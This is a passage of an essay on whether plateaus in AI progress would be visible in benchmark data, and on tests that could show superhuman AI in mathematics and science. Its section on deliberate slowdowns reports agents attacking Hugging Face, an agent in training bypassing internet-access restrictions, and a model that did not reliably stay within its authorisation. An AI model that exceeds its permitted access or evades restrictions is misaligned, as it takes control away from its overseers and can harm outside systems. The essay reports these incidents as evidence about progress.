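In a closer test, researchers would pay people a bonus that they lose if they accept a bad offer, and either an AI or an experienced salesperson would argue for accepting it. The stakes would have to be low for ethical reasons, so even this test would reveal little about whether people could be persuaded to give up their life savings. It would at least measure persuasion that leaves people worse off and benefits nobody they care about.

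The persuasion prediction is therefore untested in the form Narayanan and Kapoor gave it. The broader claim that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion is false for text conversations about policy and small donations. Their prediction also concerns how often a persuader succeeds, not how many people it can reach. An AI no better than a human fraudster at deceiving any one person could still hold ten thousand conversations at once.

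## How a plateau would show in the data

If AI forecasters' scores stopped rising now, the chart would look the same whether forecasts had become as accurate as they can be, the systems had stopped improving, or the test could no longer measure their progress.

Suppose a translation program's test score rises for three years and then stays at 94 per cent. The answer key may be wrong for the other 6 per cent of the sentences. Those sentences may instead be so ambiguous that nobody could tell what their writers meant. Or the program may have stopped improving, although better translations exist. Expert translators could check the disputed sentences. If they preferred the program's versions, the answer key would be at fault. If they could not agree on anything better, further improvement on the task would probably be impossible. If they agreed on better translations, and later versions of the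 program kept missing them, the program would have reached a plateau.

Experts can't make this check once the program translates better than they do, which is one form of the Evaluation Problem.

### Tests that run out first

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems in the set. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58 per cent, and AI scores would have levelled off there however good the systems became. Some errors were probably less serious, so the false ceiling may have been higher, but nobody knew where it was before the correction.

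AI systems then solved all of the hardest problems, Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system at the launch in July 2025 solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set of 43 and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Later systems can't exceed that result, so their Tier 4 scores won't show whether they are better mathematicians.

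SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair faults in real software by running tests on each repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that repaired every fault correctly might have scored only around 84 per cent, and scores could level off while models were still improving. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores without any gain in skill.

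A few broken tasks greatly affect measurements of a model's reliability. In a January note, METR (2026) considers measuring the longest tasks that models complete 99 per cent of the time. If broken tasks limited every model to a 98 per cent success rate, this method would give a length of zero for all of them, including a model that never made a mistake.

Scores can also stay flat because a test is too hard. Two systems that both score zero may differ greatly in ability, and the weaker one may improve for years before it solves its first problem.

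### Why METR's time horizon became hard to read

METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, has no maximum score. METR records how long human experts take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to that time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon therefore measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person would.

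The horizon can keep rising only while METR has long enough tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. If a model completes most of those, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate drops to half.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That is roughly a twelvefold range, or more than three and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, the interval covers about 14 months of progress, so a year-long halt could go unnoticed. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times humans take on the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

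In May METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had just tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. If every later model had received the same estimate, the chart would have flattened even if progress had continued at the same pace.

Corrections can also change the shape of the curve. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent and for earlier models by less. The fix made growth look slower at the recent end of the chart, where a plateau would first appear.

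Even with perfect data, equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a system's ability improved at a constant rate, its horizon would have grown quickly up to about 30 minutes and then more slowly.

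Growth in the actual horizons sped up instead. They rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling about every five months. Over the next six months they reached 12 hours with Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months. The second figure is rough because the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, but there was no sign of a slowdown after the easy range.

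Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Without such a unit, one cannot say whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. A complete halt is easier to recognise than a slowdown, because zero improvement is zero in any units, provided the test still has room to show improvement.

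### Why an S-curve is hard to see coming

Exponential growth in a finite world eventually slows, and Genewein and colleagues expect friction of some kind to bend even self-improving AI into an S-shaped curve. The simplest such curve is the logistic. Let K be the ceiling, and E the level that the original exponential growth would have reached by now. The actual level y is then

$$y = \frac{E}{1+E/K} = E\left(1-\frac{y}{K}\right)$$

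The shortfall from the exponential is equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10 per cent of its ceiling, a logistic curve lies only 10 per cent below the exponential it began as, and at half its ceiling it lies 50 per cent below. The growth rate falls by the same percentage. This is how a measure that began by doubling every four months would behave:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at that point | Time left until halfway to the ceiling |
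|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4.04 months | 27 months |
| 5 per cent | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| 10 per cent | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 20 per cent | 5 months | 8 months |
| 50 per cent | 8 months | None |

At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the shortfall is half as large as METR's correction in March. About a year later, the curve reaches half the ceiling and has less than one doubling left. Even then, the 50 per cent shortfall would fit inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. A forecaster who waited for clear evidence of the bend would therefore get it when most of the growth was over.

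Early data can't show where the ceiling is either. Suppose exponential growth would have reached a level of 5 by now. Logistic growth would have reached 4.76 with a ceiling of 100 and 4.98 with a ceiling of 1,000, so a measurement error of about 4 per cent is enough to hide a tenfold difference between ceilings. METR cites this problem and the absence of any slowdown in its time horizons as reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to them.

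A bend in the curve may also reflect the limits of one method rather than of AI as a whole. Carlini recalls people saying in 2024 that language models had levelled off around GPT-4, shortly before reinforcement learning produced o1 and R1. In March 2025 he saw another possible sign of a plateau in GPT-4.5, which did only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every test. Scores have risen a long way since. Similarly, engineers could never have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but transistors replaced the tubes. Anyone predicting a lasting plateau has to argue both that the current method is near its limit and that nobody will find a successor in time.

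### What could run short

Growth in capability can also stop because an input runs out, and inputs may be easier to track than capability itself. Besides training data, the main inputs are computing power, electricity, money and research effort.

Genewein and colleagues break down the growth of effective computing power into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same hardware about three times as effective. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten.

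Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, $10 billion becomes almost $1 trillion in five years and about $95 trillion in ten, which is most of what the world economy now produces in a year. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective computing power by 4.5 each year, and an increase that used to take 12 months would take about 19. That would be a slowdown rather than a plateau, unless algorithms also stopped improving because researchers had no extra computing power for larger experiments.

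Electricity could run short sooner than money in some places. Suppose computing power at the largest sites grows fourfold a year and chips do 1.5 times as much work per unit of energy each year. Electricity demand then grows about 2.7-fold a year, and a site that draws one gigawatt today needs about 135 gigawatts in five years, more than a quarter of average US electricity use. Adding chips also brings diminishing returns if they spend more time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Genewein and colleagues list this as a separate constraint.

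Whether investors keep funding AI depends on what it earns. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reports that a long-running Stanford study finds that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that scaling is running into limits. Carlini compares the risk that investors stop funding AI to what happened to NASA. In 1958 the agency received 0.1 per cent of the US federal budget. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and anyone extrapolating from a chart of achievements in space would have predicted bases on the Moon. Within another five years NASA's share of the budget had halved, and it never recovered. No one could have predicted this from the record of launches, because the limit was the public's willingness to pay.

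If money ran short, use of AI could still grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stops growing. At a fourfold yearly fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Growth in revenue or users is therefore poor evidence that the best systems are still improving.

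### When each advance takes more research

A decline in research productivity can stay hidden for decades. Chips improved at a steady exponential rate, but Bloom and co-authors estimate that the number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law grew 18-fold. Over roughly 45 years, this means each researcher's contribution to the rate of progress halved about every 11 years. Measuring the gain per researcher would have revealed the decline, but chip progress alone did not show it because the industry kept hiring.

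Genewein and colleagues reply that companies could multiply artificial researchers in hours or weeks, and their argument looks strong in these terms. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and each doubling has needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the last. AI algorithms become three times more efficient each year. If each doubling of their efficiency also took 14 per cent more research effort than the last, the field would need about 23 per cent more effort each year. Tenfold growth in effective computing power would cover this increase many times over.

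The weak point is still the assumption that another copy is as useful as another researcher. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from experiments that adding agents mostly speeds up problem-solving, and that the benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges having less experimental data than one would like. If he is right, a company could run millions of artificial researchers and still see its rate of discovery level off. Those researchers would also have to share computing power with their own experiments.

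### Where the measures stand

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest of the regular measures. It combines many tests by the same principle that lets chess ratings compare players who have never met. Different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, so a statistical model can estimate how capable each system is and how hard each test is at the same time. When systems exhaust one test, harder ones take over. Epoch AI gives these scores for leading systems in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026):

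| System | Date | Index | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 16 |

Scores differ slightly between editions of the index, so small differences in the last column mean little. Epoch describes a change of pace in 2024 and steady growth of about 14 or 15 points a year since then. These numbers show no plateau up to September 2026.

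Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more abruptly. The test places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) then reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up used for every developer's model and 99.9 per cent in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

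The 37 points between those results came from the software around the model. If the next few models all scored about 65 per cent in the standard set-up, progress would seem to have stopped, even though they might solve almost everything in the other one. The standard figure is fairer for comparing developers, but a claim about what AI can't do has to be based on the best set-up anyone has found.

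METR's time horizons have become more informative again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

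Models did much worse on the tasks in the update that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results fit the view that AI will advance furthest where a computer can check the answers. They are not evidence of a plateau in judgement, because they come from a single date, and FrontierMath's Tier 4 also looked nearly impossible when it was new.

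Agents' success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks have more room to rise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October they rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so some of the rise could come from a change in the mix of tasks.

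Sceptics take the same data as a sign of weakness. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Success rates can double in seven months and still fall behind a forecast. Naam's evidence counts against the steepest forecasts, but it doesn't show a plateau, because the length of task was still growing.

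### Slowing after 2027, or acceleration

In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power, the philosopher Toby Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Progress could slow because reinforcement learning has recently grown by taking a larger share of training budgets. Suppose its share rose from 1 to 50 per cent in two years while the budgets themselves grew fourfold a year. The computing power used for reinforcement learning would have grown about 28-fold a year. Its share could then double only once more, so its growth would soon fall to the budgets' fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often built on reinforcement learning, have begun to match or overtake the first stage in computing power, so much of this one-off gain may already have happened.

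The best evidence for acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026 and is summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident in the conclusion.

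METR said it might have overestimated the acceleration, because the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The result is also in tension with Epoch's figure of a steady 14 points a year for the best systems. Part of the explanation may be that a company can speed up by catching up with its rivals, which doesn't move the frontier. Another part is that METR counted models Anthropic had not released. In his commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi says that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this out. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than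 a year away.

METR's forecast covers the 12 months to the autumn of 2027, so it partly overlaps with Ord's. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because progress could slow appreciably without hitting an obstacle that stops it. If Ord is right, the gain from each increase in computing power should begin to shrink in 2027, perhaps before growth in the headline scores slows.

### What would count as a plateau

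A convincing plateau would appear in several independent measures at once. Tests are not independent if they share their tasks, or if they all cover work that a computer can check. An index of mathematics and programming could level off while models improved at drafting contracts, or keep rising after progress in everything else had stopped. The measures would also need to leave room for higher scores, by including problems that models had not solved but that somebody had shown to be solvable.

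For a plateau in scores to be good evidence of a limit, computing power and research would have to keep growing. If they stopped growing when the scores did, the plateau would reflect a lack of money, and progress might resume with new funding. If developers spent four times as much each year and scores did not improve, they would have much better reason to think the method had reached its limit.

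Progress would have to stop at several developers, because one company can lose a year to a failed training run or a bad design. The halt would also have to last. The Epoch index rises 14 points a year, so six months without progress would leave it seven points below its trend, nearly the distance from o1 to GPT-5. That gap should be noticeable within a year, but it would take longer to rule out that progress will restart with a new method like the one that ended the supposed plateau of 2024. When Genewein and colleagues distinguish a plateau from friction, they have in mind a halt of some years.

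None of the measures currently meets these conditions. Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 are flat because systems have solved it, and the index, the horizons and OpenAI's success rates were still rising when last measured.

### Slowing down by choice

Developers can also slow down deliberately, and several did in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

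OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on internet access. It said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that it also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

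The short pauses would not show in the data. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on the Epoch index, no more than the difference between two editions of it. A year-long pause would produce a flat line that looked like a technical limit from the scores alone. The forecast would be different, though, because a developer can end a pause whenever it decides to. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the factors that could hold AI back, but they expect economic and military competition to push against it.

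A decision not to release a model is harder to detect than a pause in training, because computing power may keep rising while public scores stay flat. GPT-6.1 Astra had gone through internal tests, but it would not have appeared on a chart of public models. To tell restraint from a real limit, outsiders need to know what developers have trained and how well it performs. METR obtained that kind of access at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

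## Tasks that would separate a superhuman system from a human-level one

Rising scores show that AI is improving, but only a direct comparison can show whether it outperforms people. The result of that comparison depends heavily on the conditions.

Suppose an AI system and a patent attorney both search for earlier inventions that resemble a new one. In ten minutes, the system finds 70 per cent of the relevant documents and the attorney finds 5 per cent. In two days, the system finds only 75 per cent and the attorney finds 90 per cent. The system is superhuman with a ten-minute limit but worse than the attorney with a two-day limit. A spending limit of $50 a search would favour the system again, since $50 buys very little of the attorney's time.

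A fair test must specify which people the system is compared with and the time, budget and tools each side is allowed. The problems must be new to both sides, because a system that has already seen an answer only needs to recall it. Someone must also be able to check answers that no person could have produced.

That last condition is easier to meet in mathematics than elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a set of unsolved problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. One problem is to find a curve with a rare property, which may take years, but a program can test a candidate. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) sets out the other conditions. A model gets four runs at each problem and can write up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run. A solution that the program accepts counts only after a mathematician confirms it.

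Early claims of superhuman AI often ignored such conditions. Around 2020, language models overtook the recorded human scores on SQuAD and SuperGLUE, two well-known tests of reading and reasoning. Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argued in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the comparisons were unfair. Some human scores came from a small sample of the questions, while the models answered the full set. The people were often crowd workers, and the test makers had reported little about these workers' pay and background. Some of the official answers were also wrong, and models could learn patterns in the answer key from thousands of training examples. A model could therefore beat the "human" score without reading better than an attentive adult.

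### Average strength and worst-case strength

A system can beat everyone on average and still have a weakness that an informed opponent can exploit almost every time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find faults in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays far better than people, even though amateurs could beat their program. Its most effective method was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late.

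People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Tseng and colleagues (2024) later tested several defenses for Go programs, but newly trained attackers still beat the defended programs.

Ordinary matches would rarely reveal such a fault. If the dangerous pattern arises by chance in one game in 10,000, a match of 1,000 games has about a 90 per cent chance of never containing it. A rare blunder does little harm in a program that suggests moves for a student to study, but it matters more in one that guards a bank's network, because attackers look for blunders.

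In research, the best attempt often matters more than the average or the worst. One correct proof settles a problem no matter how many other attempts failed, as long as someone can recognise it as correct.

### Unsolved problems as a test

To solve an open problem, a system has to do better than everyone who has tried it. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of such problems, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes answers to them as AI's greatest successes in mathematics.

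A problem can stay open for decades because hardly anyone has tried to solve it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports a warning from Tao, a leading mathematician, that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones have never had serious attention. In January 2026 Tao estimated that AI could solve 1 or 2 per cent of the open ones with minimal human help. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of attempts that showed a similar success rate, mostly on easier problems.

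The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that by April the model had found a solution, in about 80 minutes, by linking the structure of whole numbers to the theory of random processes. Tao said that nobody had described this link before and that it could matter well beyond this problem. A mathematician who was about to join OpenAI said people had missed the link despite years of work on the problem.

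Individual successes of this kind are weak evidence of general ability. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists four reasons that Tao gave in a 2026 lecture: companies announce successes but not failures, they often don't disclose the cost, outsiders can't tell how much human experts helped, and parts of a solution may already exist in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically given different models the same problems.

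Their own test avoids all of these faults except the possible overlap with earlier literature. Bloom chose 68 problems from 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. Each AI system works without human guidance and may spend $300 per problem. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and four other systems solved none.

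Two successes are too few to rank the systems. A system with a 3 per cent chance of solving each problem would fail at all 68 about one time in eight, so some of the systems that scored zero may be as good as Astra.

A score of 3 per cent also doesn't mean that AI is worse than people at these problems, because Bloom chose only ones that nobody had solved. At $100 an hour, $300 buys three hours of a mathematician's time, and few mathematicians would expect to settle any of the 68 problems at three hours each. The set also left out whatever AI had solved before August 2026, though Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* gives Bloom's estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre.

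This helps to reconcile the low score with the claim in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) that the leading systems are superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. djbinder bases the claim on the dozens of open problems that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved within a few months. No individual mathematician works at that rate, but the profession publishes tens of thousands of papers a year, so the claim is much stronger when AI is compared with one person than with the whole field.

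### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI spent far more than $300 on its best-known problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

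According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. The agents wrote 32,500 times as many tokens as Epoch allows for all four runs at one of its *Open Problems*. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, their output would have cost $1.3 million, more than 4,000 times the budget for an Erdős problem. A test with a small fixed budget is good for comparing models, but it can't show what a company could achieve by spending freely.

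NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians think the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize problem allows this, but proving a breakdown without such a force would be a stronger result.

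People were already close to an answer. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem to be solved. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Even a rumour helps, because it suggests which problems are within reach. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that there were further rumours about the proof's origins and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

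The result is therefore better evidence of the agents' speed and numbers than of a new kind of mind. They finished in less than four days, working a combined 880,000 hours, which is as much as 440 people work in a year. People would probably have solved the problem too, but it would have taken them longer.

In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. Readers can infer little about the model's success rate from the number of manuscripts unless OpenAI also discloses how many problems the model attempted. One of the results narrowed down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and another proof improved on it within seven weeks.

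### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, specifies exactly where all the important zeros of the zeta function lie, and so how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim correctly states the Riemann Hypothesis. People therefore had to check the statement as well as the proof.

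They did so within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community and of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified both. They used several independent proof checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they can't accept a wrong argument. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. In *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Eisenstadt and Metz report that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also verified the proof himself.

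The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge says the method also proves a more general version. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award him the prize and that no human yet fully understood the proof.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can exceed the best mathematicians at a task they care about. Many of them had tried to prove the hypothesis, so it didn't stay open through neglect. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says that some forecasters had expected it to remain unproven until 2035, and that Tao had suggested in October that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

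Even so, a proof that nobody understands may still be within human understanding. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 17 working years to read this one once. A human-level mind that wrote fast enough could produce something too long for anyone to read. If mathematicians eventually find a short core in the argument and can teach it to students, the idea was within human reach.

### Rediscovering general relativity

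A proof answers a question that somebody has already asked, whereas Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI can create a new theory. Genewein and colleagues quote him asking whether a system with the same information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said that no system could.

Genewein and colleagues think the hallmark of ASI may be creating a new way of thinking, rather than combining or exploring existing ideas. They class most of AI's achievements as combining or exploring existing ideas. Their examples include a surprising move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, new theorems, and AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures.

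In the Einstein test, a judge could check a system's theory against two measurements, even if the theory looked nothing like Einstein's. Astronomers knew before 1900 that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. General relativity gives that figure without any adjustment. It also predicts how far the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers first measured in 1919.

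Running the test is harder, because current models have read about relativity. Researchers would have to train a model only on old text, as in the thought experiment about pre-Newtonian science. Researchers in Zurich helped build one such family of small models, Ranke-4B, whose earliest cut-off date is 1913. But people wrote far less before 1913 than they have since, so a model trained on that text is likely to be much weaker than a modern one for reasons unrelated to creativity. Later knowledge can also leak in through a modern preface or a wrongly dated book. The questioner can give the answer away too, for example by suggesting that gravity might be a matter of geometry.

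Passing the test would show that the system matched one of the best physicists in history, but failing would mean little, since nearly every physicist alive in 1910 would also have failed. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915, so a system that needed only a week would be weakly superhuman even compared with him. The test can't show strong superhumanity, because a person has already done the task.

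A better version of the test would use many discoveries. Researchers could list 100 findings from the 20 years after a model's cut-off date, including modest ones that several people made independently, and count how many the model reached. This would give them a score instead of a single yes or no, and they could check whether the model matched an ordinary scientist before comparing it with Einstein.

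### Research that other experts would accept

Everyday research is another possible test, since it involves choosing methods and interpreting results as well as solving a stated problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not have read the answers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

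The study used new problems and expert judges, which many tests lack, but it covered only two cases. NeurIPS turns down about three-quarters of the papers it receives, so judges as strict as the conference would reject both of two average human papers 56 per cent of the time. The judges had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to a different approach. The results are a reason to doubt that these agents match good researchers at open-ended work, but they are too few to show how far behind the agents are.

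A dispute over an enzyme system shows why testers must also record what the AI was told. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover the enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude started from those findings, it may have contributed a useful last step, the whole idea or very little. To find out, one would need the full record of the conversations and, ideally, a second run in which the model received only published work.

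### A whole research field working for ten years

The definition of ASI that Genewein and colleagues use requires a system to beat tens of thousands of experts who have ten years but only the technology and textbooks of 2010.

This limit prevents them from building their own ASI but still lets them build narrower AI. Real researchers, starting from 2010 technology, had AlphaGo by 2016 and, by 2020, a version of AlphaFold that predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods. An ASI competing with such a group at predicting protein structures might therefore have to beat a program like AlphaFold as well as a large number of biologists.

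A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not have reached this level even on that one problem. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 200,000 years of work. If an average of 100 mathematicians had worked full time on the hypothesis since 1859, they would have put in about 16,700 years, less than a tenth as much. Nobody knows whether the larger group would have found a proof. The system would also have to outperform the group at virtually every other task to reach this level.

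Genewein and colleagues say that a benchmark built on this comparison would be completely impractical because it would take so long and involve so many people. They add that we would certainly not recognise an ASI from its work on mundane tasks.

One suggested substitute is compression. A system that finds the pattern in some data can describe the data more briefly. The first million digits of π look random, for example, but a short program can print them all. The score is the length of the description, and anyone can check a description by running it and comparing the output with the original. The test needs no human answers, and its scores can go beyond human level. But nobody knows how well skill at compression would predict skill at medicine or law.

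Another substitute is to measure intelligence indirectly, through economic productivity or the efficient use of resources. These measures cover work that matters to people, but they depend on a system's price, speed and number of running copies as well as its ability.

### When human help adds nothing

One can compare a machine working alone with the same machine working with people, instead of having people compete against it. If the team does better, the people still contribute something. Genewein and colleagues consider defining ASI as a system that performs virtually the same with or without a large group of human helpers. They don't adopt this definition, partly because it may be much stricter than their own.

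Chess has the longest record of teams that combine people and computers. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult computers. Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the computer-assisted match ended 3–3, which suggests that the computers narrowed the gap between the players. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov credited their skill at working with the machines. By about 2016 teams had begun to lose to programs playing alone.

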